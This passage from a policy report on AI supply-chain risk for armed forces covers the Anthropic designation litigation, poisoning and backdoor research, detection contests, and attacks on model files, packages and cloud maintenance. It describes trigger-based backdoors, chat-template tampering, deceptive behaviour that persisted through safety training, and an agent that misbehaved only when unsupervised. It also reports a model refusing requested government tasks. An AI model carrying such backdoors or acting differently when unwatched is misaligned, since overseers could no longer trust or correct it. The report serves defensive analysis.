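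The second designation relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, in a majority opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks.

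Section 3252 therefore covers only an adversary who subverts a system, whereas section 4713 covers anyone who manipulates one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower wording, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts disagreed about the department's motive. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

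Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should take its meaning from them. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor that enforces lawful but unwelcome restrictions. The National Law Review gives two everyday examples, a company that can cut off a customer for non-payment and a developer that can push out an update. Nearly all suppliers of hosted AI services can do both. The court did not decide either example, but both follow fairly directly from its reading.

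Reliability was central to the majority's reasoning. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users requested. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as concluding that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

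The remarks about unpredictability apply to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The majority's stronger, narrower argument is that Anthropic had shown it would insist on limits the department rejected, and was technically able to train such limits into future models. This is compatible with Lin's finding that the company could not access a deployed copy.

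On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by then. Unless the court changes the result, the department can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

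### Service failures and withdrawals elsewhere

A supplier's safeguards can obstruct the people defending a network. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which required submitting the attackers' commands and malicious code. The models' safety systems could not tell the defenders from attackers and blocked the requests.

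The team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. He also accepts that the safeguards had a purpose, since a model that can reconstruct an attack can help someone carry one out. He would give verified defenders access to less restricted models and log everything they do.

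A military team might not have the same alternative. A US unit would need a waiver from the 2026 defence act's ban on Chinese AI, and the waiver might not arrive in time. An American open-weights model, already installed and tested, would avoid that problem, but it would also remove outside controls on anyone who stole the model or misused it from within.

Ukraine's use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows how much power the operator of a hosted service can have during a war. In 2022 Ukrainian officials asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs the company, publicly confirmed in 2023 that he had refused, writing that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered coverage shut down in parts of Ukraine during a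 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and the shutdown remains disputed. Starlink is a communications network rather than an AI model, so the comparison applies mainly to models that a supplier hosts.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians and that the company had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content.

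Microsoft learned about the use from journalists, so its terms had done little until then. The withdrawal may also have had limited effect, because the Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August article.

### Supplier limits as a hazard and a safeguard

The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter access can create an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. This is correct for every supplier that hosts a model, because an engineer who designs a weapon system has to ask what happens if a component stops working, whatever the reason. An analysis in Lawfare also accepted that there were concerns about vendor reliability with Claude, although it concluded that the designation went beyond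 what the law allowed.

Supplier limits can also prevent failures, because a model may be unable to perform a lawful use dependably. The "any lawful use" rule leaves the defence user to judge whether the model is dependable enough, though that user may know much less than the supplier about how it fails. Hegseth himself called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, according to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account. If Amodei was right about autonomous weapons, removing the restriction from the contract would not have made the model more reliable.

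A usage term is a weak safeguard when the supplier can neither monitor nor enforce it. The department could also turn to a supplier that asked for no such limit, as Hegseth pointed out. Test results showing how often the model chose the wrong target, and under what conditions, would be more useful to a commander than a prohibition, and would remain useful if the department overruled the supplier. Testing cannot settle the surveillance restriction, however, because that depends on how much a government should be allowed to monitor its citizens.

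The harm a supplier's limit can cause depends partly on when the defence user learns of it. If the supplier discloses before purchase that a model will refuse to select targets, the integrator can design the system around the refusal or choose another model. People could die if an operator first discovers it during an attack. Trained refusals are hard to disclose fully because even the supplier cannot list every request that will trigger one.

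### Lock-in and private ownership

Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier once other systems depend on its product. With language models, it grows as integrators write prompts, tests and software around one model's behaviour. The department gave its components 180 days to remove Claude. Trade associations told Lin that contractors would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted the secretary's preference for removing Claude entirely, partly because reviewing each use separately would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

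The department depended on Claude, but replacing it was a matter of months. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The department had agreements with eight other companies for classified networks, so its dependence came more from Claude's use in particular systems than from a shortage of suppliers. A smaller country with fewer willing suppliers could find switching much harder.

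Lock-in can weaken oversight because a customer that cannot leave quickly has less power to demand access to training records or advance notice of changes. Exit plans and update clauses can restore some of that power. Private suppliers also limit oversight by treating their training data and methods as trade secrets. In the Anthropic case, the department could test how Claude behaved but could not trace a refusal or a bias to its source. Its lawyers could cite only "trust" when they had to explain what made this supplier riskier than others.

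Open weights would solve only part of this problem. A defence user could keep a fixed version of the model, retrain it and study it without the supplier's permission, but the developer may still keep the training data private. Researchers also cannot reliably work out from the weights alone why a model behaves as it does, and no contract would remove that technical limit. The January directive does not help either, because permission to use a model for any lawful purpose does not include a right to inspect how the supplier made it.

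## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A defence user with no right to inspect a supplier's training data cannot check whether outsiders have poisoned it. Outsiders can do this without access to a military network, years before an armed force buys the model, and the supplier may then sell the poisoned model in good faith.

### From planted text to learned behaviour

During training, a language model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The software repeats this across the whole dataset and treats a planted page like any other.

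An attacker could publish a few hundred pages in which nonsense always follows the same rare string of characters. If a language model is trained on them, each page strengthens the association between the string and the nonsense. Ordinary pages do little to weaken it, because they don't contain the string. The trained model writes normally until someone enters the string, which acts as the trigger. An image classifier can acquire a backdoor in much the same way, from pictures that combine a small mark with a false label.

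A backdoor differs from general degradation. If someone attaches wrong labels to training images at random, the classifier becomes less accurate overall, and a routine accuracy test will reveal the loss. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants that test to find nothing. Let f₀ be the model that clean data would have produced, f the poisoned model, x an ordinary input and T(x) the same input with the trigger added. The attacker wants both of these to hold:

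- f(x) ≈ f₀(x) for almost every ordinary input x
- f(T(x)) = y*, where y* is the output the attacker has chosen

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce y*. A careful attacker also makes the trigger precise, so that users do not accidentally activate the backdoor with a similar input.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed manipulated content in Wikipedia and other open sources. Developers may later collect that content as training data, and an AI assistant trained on it could repeat a false claim to every analyst who asks. Such a claim is easier to discover than a backdoor because users can encounter it without a secret phrase.

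Some large datasets draw on many web domains, and owners sometimes let a domain expire. Whoever buys it can replace the content, and developers may keep downloading from it without noticing the change, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Insiders can sabotage training more easily. The same report cites press accounts of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who allegedly did so by altering code, though few details are public.

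### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

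The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the model's weights). Of these, 36 received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure.

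The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably broken, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training in the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows that total as a share of the standard amount of training data for each model size.

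| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, this is about one token in 620,000. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

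Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. When they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A defence user that tunes a model on its own data therefore can't count on many good examples to dilute a few bad ones from a contractor.

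The experiments made models produce gibberish, which is far from sabotaging a military system. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much bigger commercial models. More complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one particular situation, may need more poisoned examples. Most importantly, the researchers did not put their poisoned models through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they said they had not demonstrated a complete attack.

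Evidence on whether backdoors survive that further training is mixed. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, and three of the four behaviours tested survived. The gibberish attack survived even at 0.001%. In another experiment, researchers gave models deceptive behaviour that persisted through standard safety training. Training against the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better, which hid the problem. But those researchers had inserted the backdoors after the initial training, and Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor. Size is therefore a poor defence against poisoning, but nobody has shown that 250 web pages could compromise a deployed assistant.

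### Triggers in image models

Targeting aids depend on image classifiers, which attackers can backdoor with more kinds of trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition whose organisers had put 16 backdoors into one classifier of everyday photographs. A smiley-face patch, for example, made the classifier label almost any picture as a bullfrog.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Attack success rate |
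|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Smiley face | 92–98% |
| Overall visual style | Wood grain | 82–100% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | Fork | 18–43% |

The object triggers worked least often but are probably the most worrying for a military user. To use a patch or style trigger, an attacker has to alter the image or mark something in front of the camera, while an object trigger only has to be in view. If a poisoned classifier had learned to treat any lorry with a certain common tarpaulin as harmless, an enemy could use that tarpaulin without arousing suspicion. The competition doesn't show that this would work on a military classifier, which would have different training data and often different sensors.

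Hershkovitz lists target recognition and radar imagery among the military uses at risk, and warns that poisoned data could cause missed enemy forces or attacks on friendly ones. He says errors in satellite surveillance could go unnoticed for months because what is on the ground is often hard to check. In logistics, the effects of poisoning on a forecast might be mistaken for the gradual loss of accuracy that is normal in models. These scenarios are based on reasoning rather than measurement, but they show where a backdoor would be hardest to notice.

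### Backdoors split between components

A defence system may combine a base model from one company with components from several others, such as adapters, which are small files of extra weights that customise a model for a task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) showed that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters, and noted that users often install them after little more than a quick check. An integrator could test the base model thoroughly and then unknowingly introduce a backdoor by adding an adapter.

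Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, went further by dividing an attack between a wrapper, which is code that prepares requests for a model and formats its answers, and a metadata file, which stores settings that the wrapper reads. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching coded values in the metadata. The wrapper altered the model's answers only when both files were in place and a secret key was available as the system ran. They tested the method on 15 models.

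Inspectors could easily spot versions that put the whole attack in one file, but the split version required them to compare the files. The need for a key is a practical obstacle for the attacker, because someone has to supply it inside the customer's own environment. The model's weights and training data stay clean, so this is poisoning only in a loose sense and is closer to tampering with finished model files. For a defence user, the main lesson is that finding nothing wrong with each component separately does not show that the assembled system is safe.

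### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

An acceptance test usually gives a model a large sample of realistic inputs and counts the errors. A backdoor affects the result only if the sample includes the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the bad output, which might be only a slightly lower threat rating.

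That calculation understates the problem, because a trigger need not be a fixed sequence. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and the backdoored model revealed its confidential setup instructions when the input was long enough. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on the sorting task, compared with 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, a difference too small for any acceptance test to flag.

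An attack that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Writing style can also trigger a backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) considers an office assistant that summarises incoming email. The attacker distributes the backdoored model and later sends an email containing a few sentences in the style of poetry or the Bible. The assistant then adds the attacker's chosen text to its summary. The sentences contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss them.

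Testing can even remove the condition that triggers the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an agent worked out whether a person was supervising it and acted maliciously only when it concluded that nobody was. Such an agent would look safe in closely supervised trials.

### What detectors can find

The largest public effort to detect backdoors is TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2019. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran its contests, in which research teams submitted software to distinguish models with backdoors from clean ones, without seeing the test models. Evaluators built 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many buyers cannot see the training data.

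The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that reliably forces one particular output. It requires far more computing but was probably the programme's most successful method.

Reese and colleagues report the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The table shows the best trigger-inversion results from a selection of contests.

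| Contest | Models in test set | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. One of the winning methods, a scanner called BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. When a backdoored model receives the first token of that output, it tends to complete the rest with unusual confidence, even without the trigger. The scanner can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the first one, which takes 50,000 attempts instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴. In a wider trial on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while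 adaptations of older methods averaged 0.61. But the method depends on the attacker wanting a fixed piece of text. It would probably miss the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and it might miss one that biased assessments but worded them differently each time.

Detectors can also do worse on weaker backdoors. The evaluators had admitted language models to the April 2024 contest only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on a set that included models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. The problem isn't universal, since detectors in an earlier contest on question answering lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. Still, an attacker might accept a less reliable trigger to improve the chance of escaping detection.

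False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A model can learn an accidental shortcut from clean data, such as associating cows with grass because most pictures of cows also show grass. A detector may wrongly flag the shortcut as a planted trigger, and an enemy may be able to exploit it like one. Defence users need to respond differently to the two cases, because only a planted trigger means there is a saboteur to find.

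Such errors matter more outside a contest, where far fewer than half of all models are likely to contain backdoors. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models it would raise about 101 alarms, of which fewer than one, on average, would be real. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a detector is more useful for choosing which models to study closely than for proving sabotage.

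Detectors also tended to be tuned to the contest they were built for. Their results changed sharply with choices such as how fast and how long the evaluators had trained the models, which a real attacker would control. The largest models in the programme had about 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues consider the older methods impractical for today's largest language models. If the supplier hosts the model and keeps the weights, a defence user can't analyse them at all.

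Backdoors are hard to remove even after they are found. In one contest on street-sign classifiers, simply deleting some of the network's connections left triggers working 24% of the time and reduced accuracy to 51% on classifiers that had never contained a backdoor. A user who did this as a precaution could therefore ruin a sound model. The best method reported cut the triggers' success to 7% with little loss of accuracy, but its developers had prepared it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. A defence user who suspects that a single large language model has a backdoor has no comparable collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains an unsolved problem.

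### Secret training data and the lack of a confirmed military case

Poisoning gives defenders one advantage. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned material first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. If a commercial supplier keeps its training data secret, the defence user can inspect only the finished model. After an alarm, an investigator with the data could search it for the suspected trigger, which would help to tell a planted backdoor from an accidental shortcut. Without the data, the defence user has to ask the supplier, which may have no duty to look.

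Access to the training data would not solve the whole problem. Nobody can read 260 billion tokens. A filter could probably catch hundreds of random tokens in a row, but attackers can write examples that look normal. Reese and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers in which no single training picture looks suspicious. Records of where data and components came from help an investigation, but they do not prove that a model behaves safely, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes. Publishing a full dataset could also show attackers which websites a supplier collects from. Confidential access for government testers would avoid that, and a binding rule could change the outcome here, although no rule could stop a model from learning what its data contains.

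No confirmed case of a poisoned model in military service appears to be public. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen "in the wild", and scans of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Hershkovitz argued in April that poisoning was no longer hypothetical, but none of his four main cases is military, and one, about doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin, was a research study.

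This reply is somewhat persuasive, because poisoning training data is hard and a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to steal a password. The planted material has to reach the right supplier's dataset, survive filtering and later training, and still respond to the trigger in a military system that the attacker may never have seen.

But the absence of known cases is weaker evidence against backdoors than it would be against most other attacks. A backdoor causes no incident until someone uses it, and an armed force that found one would probably classify the discovery. When a military model fails, ordinary error is still the more likely explanation. A model that helps select targets is still worth searching for backdoors before use, although a clean result could not rule one out.

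## Attacks on the software, hosting and storage around a model

An attacker who cannot poison a model's training data may still be able to reach the software that loads the model, the servers that run it or the people who maintain those servers. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) concluded that for an attacker with network access, ordinary intrusion is often more practical than the mathematical attacks academic researchers study. Hackers have traditionally wanted secrets or control of a network, but an intruder in a targeting aid could do enough damage by slowing it down or by filling the screen with false detections until its operators stopped trusting it.

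### The layers around a model

A language model comes as one or more files containing the weights and usually a tokeniser, which splits text into the tokens the model reads. Loading code turns the files into a running program using open-source packages, free components that volunteers and companies maintain. An inference server then passes requests to the model and returns its answers, normally on specialised chips in a cloud company's data centre.

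| Layer | What an intruder could change | What an intruder could steal | What an intruder could switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files, adapters, tokenisers and loading code | The model's behaviour, or the code that runs as it loads | The weights | The model, by corrupting a file |
| Open-source packages | The software that trains or runs the model | Passwords and access keys on developers' machines | Updates, while engineers check for tampering |
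| Inference servers | Requests and answers | Prompts, documents and weights in memory | The service |
| Cloud accounts and support staff | Settings, permissions and installed software | Stored conversations and files | Access for every user |
| Chips and data centres | The low-level software that controls the hardware | Weights moving between components | Everything at the site |

Organisations often do not know what they have in each layer. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, draws on a multiple-choice survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, including BAE Systems, Microsoft and the British government, and a workshop with 17 people in September 2025. It reports that 78% of respondents had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain, and that 28% had changed vendors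 over trust or compliance problems.

Those percentages correspond to 14 and five of the 18 people surveyed, too few to show how common the problem is. The respondents were willing to take part in a workshop on AI supply chains, so they probably knew more about the subject than most buyers.

Plexal and GCSCC also listed "grey zones", where nobody clearly controls or is responsible for a component. Hosted models are one example, because the customer sees little of what lies behind the service. Small devices that run AI far from a data centre are another, because they often lack the memory or power for security monitoring and may stay in use after the manufacturer stops repairing them. Many military drones and sensors would fit that description.

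Government guidance identifies similar weak points. Cyber agencies from eight countries, including NCSC New Zealand and the US National Security Agency, issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which covers training data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The dangers it lists include model files that run malicious code, malware hidden among the weights, flaws in widely used packages, and contracts that leave it unclear who must secure what. The agencies advise buyers to negotiate audit rights and to require suppliers to report incidents. The guidance has no legal force, so suppliers can refuse both.

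### Model files that run code

A model's weights are numbers, but some common file formats for storing them can also hold instructions for rebuilding the program's data when someone opens the file. The best known is Python's pickle format, which can contain almost any instruction, so loading a malicious model is enough to run the attacker's program. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 such models on Hugging Face, and Smith and Ingram report that others were still being found a year later.

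The solution is to use a format that can store only numbers, and the agencies say in their guidance that such formats rarely have significant drawbacks. The problem persists when software still accepts older files. The developers of Keras, a popular AI package, added a safe loading mode, but the package still opened files from older versions without that protection, so an attacker could bypass it by labelling a new malicious file as an old one.

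Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced what happened to 16,977 Hugging Face models after a security company's scanner publicly flagged them as unsafe. They found that 3,757 of the models (22.1%) were named in the code of at least one open-source project. One flagged model, used to classify text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. Developers had built 24 other models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe file format.

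The researchers then examined 1,156 program files to see how developers loaded the flagged models. They found no sign that anyone had verified where a model came from or removed the dangerous parts, and developers often turned off safety settings. The study counted references in public code, not successful attacks, and a flag does not prove that a model contains malware. Military developers may be more careful, but integrators use many of the same open-source packages, and a scanner's warning helps little if nobody checks for it before loading the file.

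Security scanners can also miss tampering in a model file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and alters the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges each conversation into the form the model expects. When a request contained a chosen phrase, the altered template silently added instructions that the model treated as coming from its operator. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present, with no measurable loss when it was absent. The files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

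TrojAI's detectors analyse the model itself, so they would probably find nothing wrong with such a file. Filters on the user's input would also miss the added instructions, because those come from the template. Comparing the template with the developer's original would reveal the change. This check looks manageable, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among 1.8 million files in the format they studied. The attack also requires the victim to download the file from someone other than the original developer, and a defence user can forbid such downloads.

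Users often download models from third parties because many developers release only full-size models, which volunteers then compress for smaller machines. Compression stores each weight less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which this loss of precision activated a backdoor that was dormant in the full-size model. If an integrator tests a vision model on a large server and then compresses it to fit on a drone, the test results may not apply to the compressed version.

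Attackers can also tamper with other parts of the package, including adapters, tokenisers and loading code, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026). An altered tokeniser could give the model different words from the ones the user typed, and the model would then give a sensible answer to the wrong question. This example is a plausible inference from the survey's list, not a known military incident.

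### Packages, servers and chips

In December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public collection of Python software. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models. The standard installation program gave priority to the public version, so some people who installed test releases of PyTorch during a five-day period received the attackers' copy, which collected usernames, settings and files from their machines. PyTorch's maintainers removed the dependency and took control of the name.

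In 2024 intruders compromised another published AI package and used it to install software that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, according to NCSC New Zealand. They seem to have wanted money, but the same access could have let them alter models or copy weights. Researchers also found errors in the automated build system for TensorFlow, another leading toolkit, which would have let an outsider publish a malicious release. In each case, an air gap would have protected a network only until somebody copied the infected update onto it.

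In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into an update for network management software that governments and large companies used, and gained access to thousands of networks. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, but a signature only shows who released a file, not whether an intruder had already got into the company's build system.

Attackers have also broken into servers that run AI. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported intrusions into computing clusters managed with Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. The victims had left the clusters open to the internet. Ray's developer replied that the program was meant to run inside a protected network and that its open design was not a flaw. An intruder on a defence user's cluster can copy or replace a model whether or not the design counts as a flaw.

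Attackers can sometimes reach a hosted model with nothing more than stolen passwords. In May 2024 Sysdig, another security company, described criminals who used stolen cloud credentials to access hosted language models and resell that access. It estimated that a victim could face charges of more than $46,000 a day. A spy who took over an officer's account would probably be more interested in the stored conversations than in reselling access. Chinese hackers who entered Microsoft's cloud in 2023 took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. An archive of questions to a military assistant could be just as useful to a spy, who could learn from it what planners are worried about.

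Attacks on chips usually require physical access. Smith and Ingram describe a laboratory attack that recovered an entire model from the unencrypted signals passing between a graphics processor and the rest of the computer. Such an attack is unlikely in a guarded data centre but a more serious danger for an autonomous vehicle, which an enemy may capture intact. Malware has also reached chipmakers, including the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2018.

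A failure at one data centre can also disrupt many services at once. In September 2025 an accidental battery fire at a South Korean government site in Daejeon took 647 public systems offline and destroyed a file store that had no outside backup. A saboteur could cause the same loss.

### Engineers in China on the Defense Department's cloud

In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US defence department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft met this requirement with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

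An engineer in China would take on a repair request and join a video call with an escort in the United States. The engineer would then send commands for the escort to enter into the government's cloud. The work covered data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which include unclassified material that directly supports military operations.

The arrangement depended on the escort recognising a harmful command. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them said. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system agreed that an escort would not notice a malicious program with an innocent name, although he thought such a program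 could do only limited damage.

Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training and that requests went through an internal review. It also said it had told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention China or foreign engineers, according to a copy that ProPublica obtained.

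Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July 2025. In September the department barred suppliers from using staff from adversarial countries on its cloud. It also required escorts to be technically qualified and suppliers to log every command. The 2026 defence act wrote the ban into law, covering people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and required a first briefing to Congress by 1 June 2026. Hegseth had also ordered an investigation and an outside audit, but the department did not answer when ProPublica asked about their progress in December 2025.

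Nobody has shown that an engineer used this access for an attack. ProPublica did not link the work to any particular AI model, though people who maintain a cloud can affect every model that runs on it. The case is evidence that a stricter rule would have changed little without someone to check how the work was done. The department already had a strict citizenship rule, and federal guidelines recommended technically qualified escorts for maintenance work. The supplier found a way around the rule, and the officials who approved its paperwork either did not notice or did not object.

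### Security gaps in the Army's new command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's project to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through one set of software. In July 2025 the Army gave the weapons and software company Anduril a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as a "very high risk".

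The Army's prototype of NGC2, a battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir, let any authorised user open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and kept no log of what they did. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). The prototype also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed review. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

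Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of problems it had fixed in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said the company had simply turned on existing features of its Lattice software that the first prototype did not include, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). He accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith.

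Luckey's explanation is believable for the missing access controls and logs, which a developer might leave out of an early version, but it does not account for the flaws in other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process that helped the Army prioritise and mitigate cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to BNN Bloomberg.

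Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said officials should raise such concerns by talking to the right people. A conversation may well get a fault repaired sooner, but the next assessor needs a written record of which faults earlier assessors found and whether anyone fixed them.

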